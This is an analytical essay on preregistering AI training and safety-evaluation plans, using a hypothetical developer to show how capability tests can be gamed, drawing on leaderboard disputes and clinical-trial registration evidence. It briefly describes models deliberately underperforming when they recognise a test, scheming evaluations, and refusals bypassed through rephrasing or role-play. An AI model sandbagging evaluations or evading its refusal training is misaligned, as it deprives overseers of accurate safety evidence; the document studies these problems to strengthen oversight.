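To avoid committing a researcher too early, SciCheck fixes only the constraints that can be known at the outset, such as the dataset and what the finished model must achieve. The researcher can leave the exact procedure for the blueprint, which is posted after experimenting off the record.

There is a strong case for waiting to commit to settings such as the size of each weight adjustment, because engineers usually find them by trial and an earlier plan would be untested or vague. The case is weaker for the list of expected records. Before its first experiment, and without knowing its final architecture, Alder could promise to run six test suites on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That promise is specific and doesn't depend on trial runs.

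SciCheck checks whether a posted run followed its blueprint, but Nguyen and colleagues state that it doesn't check how the researcher arrived at that blueprint. A scientist who wants to trust one published model may not care about the failed attempts, but a safety regulator has to, because an experimental model that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if the company never releases it. Someone could steal it, or staff could use it internally.

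Exploration takes up most of the spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3% over periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest of the spending included experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind these estimates, also excludes "derisking runs", experiments that prepare for a final run, from its figure for OpenAI's final runs.

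At OpenAI's ratio, a register that listed only final runs would omit about nine dollars of computing for every dollar it covered. These figures are uncertain, though, and they measure spending rather than operations. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of operations is probably smaller than their share of spending. Much of the experimental computing may also go to runs too small to produce a dangerous model, but outsiders can't tell how much.

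A size threshold would bring the larger experiments into the register. But if Alder had to file a plan for any run above 10²⁵ operations, it could split a large run into pieces just below the threshold, each starting from the weights the previous piece produced. To prevent this, the rule has to count all the operations behind a model, including those used to train its starting weights. That rule would also cover a short experiment that trains the 8 × 10²⁵ checkpoint to be better at hacking, even though the experiment itself might need very few operations.

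A company might adapt its large models in thousands of small experiments, and filing a full plan for each would slow its researchers down and bury the important filings. A brief entry for each small experiment, giving its starting checkpoint, purpose and computing use, would be a reasonable compromise. The company would have to file the entry before the experiment starts, because otherwise it could leave out the experiments that turned out badly.

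### Gaps that a list can't reveal

A record may exist but contain little information. Alder could complete the grid by entering "completed, below threshold" in the empty hacking cell. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted data work, assumes that users record events honestly. Its chain shows later changes but doesn't verify that an entry was true when it was recorded. Zhao finds a similar weakness in a draft standard for AI agents. The standard's minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

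The plan can guard against records that lack detail by listing what each one must contain. The record of a test result would include hashes of the checkpoint and the test files, the settings, the score, and a hash of the model's full answers. The auditor could then ask for some of the answers and rescore them. If Alder invented the answers, repeating the test on the saved checkpoint would probably expose this, and a replay check could show whether the checkpoint came from the declared run.

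The records may also belong to another model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as described, would let a researcher commit stretches of one run and submit the model from another. They suggest checking that the weights at the end of each stretch match those at the start of the next, and that the final weights match the submitted model. This check needs only the committed hashes. Alder's auditor should compare the last tested checkpoint with the model that customers use in the same way.

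Extra records are harder to find because they leave no empty cell in the grid. If Alder saves and tests an unscheduled checkpoint at 12 × 10²⁵, an auditor could find the extra work in the cluster's storage and job records if someone other than Alder keeps them, such as the company that rents out the chips. A run that Alder never registered has no grid, and an auditor could detect it only by comparing the computing used by the declared runs with Alder's total.

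## Fixing the evaluation plan before results exist

A complete grid of records shows that a developer has a result for every test it promised, but not how it got each result. If Alder's plan only names a hacking test, Alder can run the test several times, or in several ways, and file the score it likes best. An evaluation plan has to remove that choice before the developer sees any scores.

### Why a developer may want a low score

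Scientists call a version of this problem p-hacking. A researcher tries one analysis after another until a result looks too strong to be chance, then reports only that analysis. The researcher usually wants a positive result, such as evidence that a drug works. Some drug companies have reported a different outcome from the one they originally chose to measure.

A developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none, and careless testing makes that result more likely. In a hacking test, for example, a confusing prompt, a broken tool or a short time limit lowers the model's score. In a drug trial, by contrast, careless work tends to hide a real effect, which hurts a company that hopes to find one. An AI developer can therefore gain from putting little effort into a test as well as from choosing among results.

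The gain from choosing among results is easy to calculate. Suppose Alder has to tighten its security if a model scores 50% or more on a test of 100 questions. The model's true score, its average over a great many such tests, is 55%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a single result, is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Results spread around 55% in a bell curve, so about 16% of them fall more than one standard error too low, below 50%. Even an honest developer who tests once will therefore wrongly conclude about one time in six that it doesn't have to tighten its security.

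If Alder runs ten independent tests, the chance that all ten reach the threshold is 0.841¹⁰, or 18%, so the chance that at least one falls below it is 82%. The lowest of the ten scores averages about 47%, and Alder could report that score without fabricating data.

For the ten tests to be independent, Alder would need a fresh set of questions each time. It would more likely reuse the same 100 questions with different prompts or random seeds. If those questions happen to suit the model, every score will be too high, and if they don't, every score will be too low. The scores are then correlated, and repeating the test gives Alder fewer real chances of a low one. If every pair of tests is equally correlated, the figures are:

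| Correlation between tests | Chance that at least one of ten falls below 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 82% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 1 (identical results) | 16% |

Correlation within a single test instead increases the variance of its score. Test writers often produce many questions from one template, and a model tends to get those questions right or wrong together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ when questions come in groups of *m* with a correlation of ρ within each group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Alder's standard error would rise from 5 points to almost 7, and one honest test would fail to trigger the alarm 23% of the time.

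Repeated testing does no harm if Alder has to use every result. The average of ten independent tests has a standard error of 1.6 points and would fall below 50% less than 0.1% of the time. If the tests had a correlation of 0.5, the average would fall below 50% about 9% of the time, which is still better than a single test. So the plan should state how many tests Alder will run and how it will combine them.

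These figures account only for luck. When Alder ran its hacking exercises with four different methods, the scores ranged from 11 to 24 out of 50, mostly because tools and extra attempts help a model. A developer that chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore get a favorable score without luck.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI testing involves high scores on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. People enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate and rank the models.

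*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some providers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models. A provider could then publish the best version and withhold the other scores, and the leaderboard did not show how many versions it had tested. Meta had as many as 27 versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

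LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much private testing raises a model's score. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says a figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of contests, and a 100-point lead about 64%. LMArena adds that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that new votes after release soon remove the advantage.

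Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. But LMArena does not deny that providers tested models privately and that only the results for publicly available models appeared. As a partial remedy, it promised that if a provider tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 new votes.

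As LMArena points out, a lucky rating fades on the leaderboard because people keep voting. The problem could be worse in safety testing, where nothing corrects a lucky low score if a developer runs a hacking test only once, before release.

The leaderboard also shows the difference between choosing a model and choosing a measurement. LMArena argues that it is good to help providers find their best model. Alder could likewise build 27 versions of a model and release the one that scores lowest on hacking. That would be a reasonable safety decision, but the low score would partly reflect luck, so Alder would need to retest that version on new questions. The other 26 would still be on its servers, and any of them might call for tighter security.

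Singh and colleagues recommend that the operator permanently publish every result, including those for private versions, and limit each provider to a stated number of private tests, for example three at a time. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Alder's checkpoint hashes would reveal any mismatch. By September 2025, LMArena had begun to publish a changelog for its ranking method.

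### Committing before the next model exists

Fixing a test plan in advance is harder with language models than with human volunteers, because the model is always available. A researcher can test it privately many times, register the set-up that worked, and then run it again as the official test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes avoiding this by running the registered method on the first eligible model released after registration.

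To measure how well this works, the researchers chose two tasks in which they knew the right answer, so any positive finding had to be false. In one, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Capable chatbots had not yet been released to the public, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the other, a model read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change the writers' diets, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

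The researchers then played a dishonest colleague who wants to show that AI writes many reviews, or that a diet programme works. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used leading instructions or worked examples, and others changed the randomness of the answers or put ten items into one prompt. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower at least 53% of the time. They checked whether each successful configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

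| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | Share blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of these comparisons use models that already existed when the researchers registered their method, so only a small part was committed to in advance. Of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the last model released before registration, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

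The protocol still blocked at least 60% of manipulations when the opponent registered the configuration that had given the highest false result or the one that had worked most often so far. It blocked at least 50% when it accepted models from only one company, though some of those groups were very small. It also did not hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the finding about as often as a second test of the same model did.

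Waiting for a newer model doesn't remove the need to commit to an evaluation plan in advance. Four of the six models released after registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search would probably have found one that worked. Waiting also adds little delay, since on a random day in the study period the next eligible release was a median of about ten days away.

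The 53% bar is low, however. With 100 pairs the standard error is 5 points, so a score of 53% could easily be luck. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached the bar. If success on one model told us nothing about the next, about 76% of successes would fail to recur, which is close to the 72.7% the researchers observed. The protocol may therefore have been blocking lucky results more than clever manipulation. That is still useful, because a developer choosing among ten test scores is also relying on luck.

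Frontier developers are well placed to use this protocol, because the model they most need to test doesn't exist when they write the plan. Alder could choose its prompts and tools using its previous model and file them before training the new one. That would stop it from picking whichever prompt gave the new model a low score.

Some ways of lowering a score carry over between models, though. A leading instruction may work on one model and not another, but removing software tools will probably lower both models' hacking scores. The study also covered only two-way labelling tasks and false positive findings, so it offers limited evidence about attempts to make a model look less capable.

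### What the evaluation plan should state

A plan for Alder's test might contain these entries:

| Field | Alder's entry | What Alder can't do later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Merkle root of 500 hacking exercises | Drop exercises that the model solved |
| Sampling | 100 new exercises per checkpoint, drawn with a seed that Alder can't predict | Redraw until the exercises are hard |
| Prompts and tools | Exact text, tool list, software versions | Remove a useful tool |
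| Attempts | Ten per exercise, one success counts; one rerun after a crash | Stop early, or discard successes as faulty |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for three weeks on practice exercises, and a target score on a comparison model | Give up after a weak first try |
| Statistics | Share of exercises solved, with an upper limit for luck | Choose a flattering average |
| Threshold | An upper limit of 50% or more | Move the line |
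| Decision | Tighten security within 24 hours and delay release | Argue that the result doesn't matter |

The entries on prompts and attempts need detail because these choices can greatly change a result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* reports a test of whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Combining nine models, three kinds of instruction, five questions and a few other choices gave 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment. Measured anchoring ranged from below zero, where the models' estimates moved away from the number, to more than 1.0, above the typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have claimed a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect, depending on which version they reported.

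The proposed template therefore requires the prompts word for word, the exact model version, limits on answer length, and rules for retries, refusals and unreadable answers. The rule on refusals matters a great deal for a hacking test, because Alder could count a refusal as a failure, exclude it, or try again with a model that hasn't had refusal training. These options could give very different scores, and only the last shows what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

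The plan must also specify the unit it counts, such as prompts or responses, because a developer that chooses the unit after seeing the results can pick the one with the lower rate. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a reference refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and one flagged prompt produced problematic responses in only about half of its samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses this case to show that the share of prompts and the share of responses are different quantities, and that the published numbers give only the first.

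Alder applies its threshold to an upper limit because a model can score below the threshold by luck. The upper limit is the score plus 1.645 standard errors, and it falls below the true score only about 5% of the time. With 100 questions, Alder would avoid the alarm only if the model scored below about 42%. A model whose true score is 55% would do that about once in 250 tests. Even if Alder ran ten independent tests with this model and used the lowest score, it would avoid the alarm only about 4% of the time, compared with 82% if the threshold applied to the score itself.

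This protection also causes false alarms. A model with a true score of 45%, which should pass, would set off the alarm about 74% of the time. If Alder lengthened the test to 1,000 questions, that rate would fall to about 6%. The upper-limit rule therefore gives Alder a reason to write a long test, whereas the plain rule favors a short, noisy one.

The entry for the decision is easy to leave out, but without it Alder could follow the plan perfectly, cross the threshold, and then decide the threshold had been too cautious.

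### How existing standards treat advance commitment

Several published standards cover some of these entries, but none covers all of them. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third, evaluators register their plan by depositing it in a repository that records the date. At the end of the sixth, they complete the registration with a final report that documents and explains every departure from the plan.

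Between those points, PREP-Eval lets evaluators adjust the protocol after pilot tests and the analysis after a first look at the data. This flexibility suits small and medium-sized teams, for which Carro and colleagues consider PREP-Eval most valuable, since such a team may not discover that half its questions are faulty until it runs a pilot. But a frontier developer that wants to avoid crossing a threshold could use the same freedom to soften its analysis after seeing a worrying score. This would comply with PREP-Eval as long as the developer documented the change, so readers would have to judge the developer's explanation.

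In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests when it publishes a model. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist covers many of the entries in Alder's plan, including the number of test items, the model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the scores. It also covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

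Only one checklist item, near the end, covers advance commitment. It concerns whether the report gives conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong and states whether the developer registered them beforehand. A developer could therefore choose its tests and thresholds after seeing the scores and still do well on most of the checklist. McCaslin and colleagues state that they assess the quality of reporting, not of the tests. They also mention the private variants on Chatbot Arena and warn that similar practices might appear in safety testing.

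*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that, before testing, evaluators fix the smallest difference a test must be able to detect and calculate what a clean result would prove. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and testers try 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench set. They will see no harmful answers 59% of the time. Lowering that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. If the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough.

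If the plan includes such figures, a reader can see before the run whether the test could support the claim the developer wants to make. For very rare harms, the calculation may show that no practical number of prompts would be enough and that the developer needs another kind of evidence. The paper has a single author, from a company research group, and its harm rates are assumptions, but the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check.

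PREP-Eval supplies a date, STREAM supplies a list of disclosures, and the red-team paper supplies a way to choose the size of the test, so the three documents fit together reasonably well. None of them requires anyone to register a plan, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues don't either. The paper also cites a survey in which researchers found that registration added stress and lengthened projects but still recommended it.

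### Weak tests and weak elicitation

Alder can follow a detailed plan exactly and still learn little if the test doesn't measure the danger. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) gives an example. In May 2024, Apollo built early-warning tests of whether a model could reason about itself and about what other people know, skills Apollo thought a model would need before it could scheme against its developers. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran both sets on 22 models, running each test 100 times per model, to see whether the early tests would have given a warning.

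The easy versions had some predictive value, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. In one task, a model had to write an email containing a certain word while a filter kept replacing that word. Without hints, the model had to notice the filter and edit its word list. Even very capable models often failed to check, and scored zero. Even if a plan that used the hard versions as an alarm had been registered, sealed and followed exactly, the alarm might not have gone off. Apollo describes its analysis as less rigorous than a published paper, and its scheming tests also have flaws.

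Apollo could make this comparison because it had kept its old tests and could rerun them. A committed plan allows the same kind of comparison. If Alder has filed the exercises and the threshold for each model, an auditor can later compare them with better tests and see which alarms failed.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers state the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. One assumption is that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task they stand for. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify this for human misuse, because experts can work out what a criminal would need. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might succeed by a route people hadn't considered. Under their proposal, regulators would not let development continue if a developer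 couldn't defend its assumptions. Alder's plan could list the assumptions next to the threshold, so that Alder couldn't write them later to fit the result.

A promise of three weeks' elicitation work by two engineers is checkable, but the engineers might be unskilled or might not try very hard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a positive control, a comparison model known to have the capability. If the testers' method brings out the capability in 90% of attempts on the control and produces a false finding in 10% of attempts on a harmless model, one failed attempt on the new model cuts the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the false-finding rate is 85% instead, a failed attempt cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

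Alder could train a copy of its previous model to be good at hacking and commit to a minimum score that its testers must reach with that copy. If they fall short, a low score on the new model doesn't count. According to the paper, developers routinely build such comparison models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. An outside team could also repeat the test with its own prompts and tools as another check.

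The plan can also require more effort when a score is low. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* allows staged designs in which later steps depend on earlier results, if the researcher writes the rule in advance. One of its examples is giving a model more context if its pilot accuracy is below 20%. Alder could similarly commit to two more weeks of elicitation if the model solves fewer than 10% of the practice exercises. Changing the plan mid-run for other reasons requires separate safeguards.

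### Models that recognise the test, and questions that leak

A model may perform worse on purpose if it recognises that someone is testing it. Barnett and Thiergart list this among the reasons elicitation can fail. A larger test won't solve the problem, because if the model decides once to do badly, its 1,000 answers share a single cause and the tester may learn little more from them than from one. Comparing the new model with a control doesn't help much either if only the new model hides its ability.

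Publishing the plan could make it even easier for a model to recognise the test, since the text might end up in the training data. Publishing only a hash of the plan reduces that risk, but it does not help if a model recognises tests from their general style.

Leaked questions are a more ordinary problem. A model that has seen the questions in training usually scores too high on a test of general ability. On a safety test that counts harmful answers, its score can be too low, because a developer can train it to refuse those particular questions. The model may still help if someone asks the same thing in the past tense, in another language or as part of a role-play, in which case its low score shows only that it learned to refuse the test questions.

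Training on material similar to a test can also change a model's score on it. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about live voting by people. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but a committed evaluation plan also relies on fixed questions, so the experiment is a reasonable warning for safety tests.

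Committing early makes leaks more likely. If Alder chooses its exercises before a run that lasts several months, the training team has several months in which to see them. To prevent this, an outside tester can write the exercises, and both sides can then commit in a fixed order:

1. The tester files a Merkle root of 500 exercises and keeps the text secret.
2. When a scheduled checkpoint is ready, Alder files its hash.
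3. The receipt for Alder's filing supplies the seed that picks 100 exercises not used before.
4. The tester runs them on the checkpoint, then opens them so that an auditor can confirm that they came from the original 500.

Alder hasn't seen the exercises, so it can't train the checkpoint on them. The tester can't write harder or easier ones after looking at the model. Neither side picks the sample, because the seed comes from the receipt. The register must accept only one filing for each scheduled checkpoint, or Alder could file slightly different copies until it got a sample it liked. With 100 exercises at each of five checkpoints, the tester uses every exercise exactly once.

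Hidden exercises have drawbacks too. If the test runs on Alder's computers, Alder can record the exercises, so the tester has to retire them afterwards. Readers also can't judge the quality of a hidden test. It would help to follow McCaslin and colleagues' suggestion for sensitive details, which is that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in its public report. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies maintain hidden test sets and control access to them.

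### Extra tests

A fixed plan shouldn't discourage Alder's staff from trying new tests when the model does something strange. Researchers who register their studies separate confirmatory tests, which follow the plan, from exploratory tests outside it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* allows any amount of exploration as long as the report labels it as exploratory. Staff can then register a new test to check a surprising result.

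In science, readers give an exploratory finding less weight because the researcher may have searched for it. If Alder applied that habit directly to safety, it could dismiss an alarming result because the test wasn't in the plan. Searching for a high hacking score works against Alder's interest, so a high score deserves attention even if the test was unplanned. Alder should never use a low score from an unplanned test to cancel a high score from a planned one.

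But if every unplanned high score set off the alarm, luck would cause many false alarms. A model with a true score of 45% has an 82% chance of reaching 50% at least once in ten independent tests of 100 questions. Alder's plan could require one new test with fresh exercises after any exploratory score above the threshold, and use only the new result to decide whether to raise the alarm. In that retest, the 45% model would set off the alarm about 16% of the time, and a 55% model about 84% of the time.

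This rule gives Alder a reason to explore less, or to explore off the record. The disclosure rule in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* doesn't solve this because, as its author concedes, dishonest researchers can lie. Alder's staff could lie too, and the cluster's records may not reveal an undisclosed evaluation, since an evaluation needs far less computing than a training run.

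## What registering clinical trials in advance has achieved

Medical researchers have been registering clinical trials in advance for more than twenty years, and other researchers have measured the effects. These findings are the best available evidence of what advance commitment might do for AI.

### How registration became compulsory

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The researchers name one or two of these as primary outcomes, by which they will judge the treatment, and call the rest secondary. Naming the primary outcome in advance guards against p-hacking. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in 2000. An entry gives the trial's design, who may take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. Readers can also look up earlier versions.

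Medical journals gave researchers the strongest reason to register their trials. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they want to publish in a member journal.

The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 then required registration of many trials of drugs and medical devices. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results on the register within 12 months of finishing the measurements for the primary outcome.

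### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body, funded between 1970 and 2012. They included only trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year, because researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so few failures would be missing from the count. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, but all 25 published later had.

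| Effect on the primary outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

A gap this wide would arise by luck about once in 2,000 times. But registration began for all the trials at the same time, around 2000, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the gap. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some of these explanations. For example, the later trials weren't tested against tougher alternatives, since 64% of them compared the treatment with a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The NHLBI also helped run nearly 80% of the later trials directly, whereas researchers had started most of the earlier ones on their own initiative.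 Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call the link causal.

Another possible explanation for the drop is that the later trials mostly measured outcomes that are harder to change. By a rough sort of the outcomes listed in the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged the treatment by an indirect sign of health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later trials. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This explains only part of the drop, because among the trials that counted such events, the share showing a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

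Many of the later trials also registered late. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication. Funding for 18 of the 25 began before the register opened in 2000. Two of those 18 published their results that same year, so they could have registered only months ahead. The researchers may have fixed their outcomes years earlier in private protocols, but readers can't confirm that from the register.

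A comparison within the registered trials is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on what else changed in 2000. In 12 of the 25, the researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they could have chosen the primary outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. This is close to the 57% success rate of the unregistered period.

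The registered trials support the case for committing in advance because they show how much room for choice the data gave researchers, though they don't show that the earlier researchers used it.

### What happened when someone compared the plan with the paper

In late 2015, a team at Oxford tested whether researchers report the outcomes they register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. For each trial, the team found the outcomes set before it began, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not, then looked for each one in the paper. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change, since researchers often have good reasons for one.

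The 67 trials had named 97 primary outcomes in advance, and the papers correctly reported 76% of them, but only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. The papers also contained 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, that were not labelled as new.

Leaving out secondary outcomes can hide how often a treatment failed. The average trial had named about 12. A useless drug tested on 12 independent outcomes has a 26% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one, assuming the usual 2.5% chance of a false benefit on each. A reader who sees that one success and only half of the other outcomes will think better of the drug than the full results justify.

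In all, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each of them, within the journal's time limit for letters:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
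| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, from the *BMJ*.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any change. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It said that it lacked space for every outcome and that interested readers could compare the paper with the register themselves. That comparison took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered errors in a register entry mainly the responsibility of the people who run the register.

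Editors at *Annals* made a more substantial objection. They argued that researchers learn during a trial that some of their planned outcomes were poor choices, that register entries are often vague or out of date, and that the Oxford team treated every change as a sign of bad science. Goldacre and colleagues answered that they had accepted any change the trial's paper disclosed, and had used register entries only when no earlier protocol was public, which was the case for all five *Annals* trials. One of the five papers said the protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected that paper's statement.

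The editors were right that some entries were poor. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol. The trial's researchers could have followed whichever set suited their results, as Alder could with its eight sealed plans.

COMPare covers only six weeks at five prominent journals, and a single missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. Goldacre and colleagues also didn't try to judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusion. But they published their working for every trial, and the authors and editors whose trials they criticised found two real mistakes among the 756 recorded discrepancies. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, which found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

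Problems also persisted after the first COMPare letters. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined large late-stage trials published in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of them, the published results differed in at least one respect from those the same researchers had posted on the register.

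Registration had made it possible to find the discrepancies, but editors didn't reliably check for them, and most didn't act when someone else checked. The Oxford team had planned to continue after the six weeks but gave up because of the workload and because journals were rejecting most of the letters.

### Results that never arrived

The 2007 law set a deadline for reporting results, so anyone can count the trials that miss it. The count became reliable only after a government rule published in 2016 defined exactly which trials the law covered. The first trials under that rule had to report in January 2018.

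DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, wrote software that downloaded the whole register and checked each entry against the legal requirement to report results. In September 2019 it identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

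Drug and device companies were more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals. Organisations with many registered trials also did far better than those with few. Trials run by the US government did worst, with 31% on time.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, more than $10,000 for each day its results are late. DeVito and colleagues thought that poor compliance probably reflected a lack of enforcement, and the later record supports them. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight formal notices by July 2026, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. In November 2026, Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* reported letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex.

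In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results, and asked them to comply voluntarily. Among trials very likely to fall under the law, 29.6% had no results (FDA, 2026). The Oxford figure for 2019 works out at 36%. Reporting may have improved a little, but the two counts used different methods.

Enforcement appears to work when the FDA uses it, though the evidence is thin. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, reported in a white paper that the FDA's notices had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply, but the agency had sent only five at that point.

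Sponsors also report more reliably when they need the regulator's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA had approved. Of the 101 trials from before the 2007 law applied, 10% had posted results on the register, compared with all 41 of the later trials. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten went unpublished and seven appeared in print with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the later trials lacked a positive result, and all six appeared in print, one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few to show much about publication, but the increase in posted results is large enough to take seriously.

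Similarly, the FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. In July 2026 the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) described research in *JAMA Network Open* that found companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and published the vast majority of the results. The regulator had asked a named company for a particular study, so a missing one was easy to notice, and the company had a product to protect.

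A disclosure deadline can also be avoided if it starts only when a trial is marked finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites work by Jones and colleagues showing that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" so that they would never have to disclose the results. An AI developer could similarly avoid disclosure by declaring that a run had paused, so the deadline for opening a filed plan should be a calendar date that doesn't depend on the run finishing.

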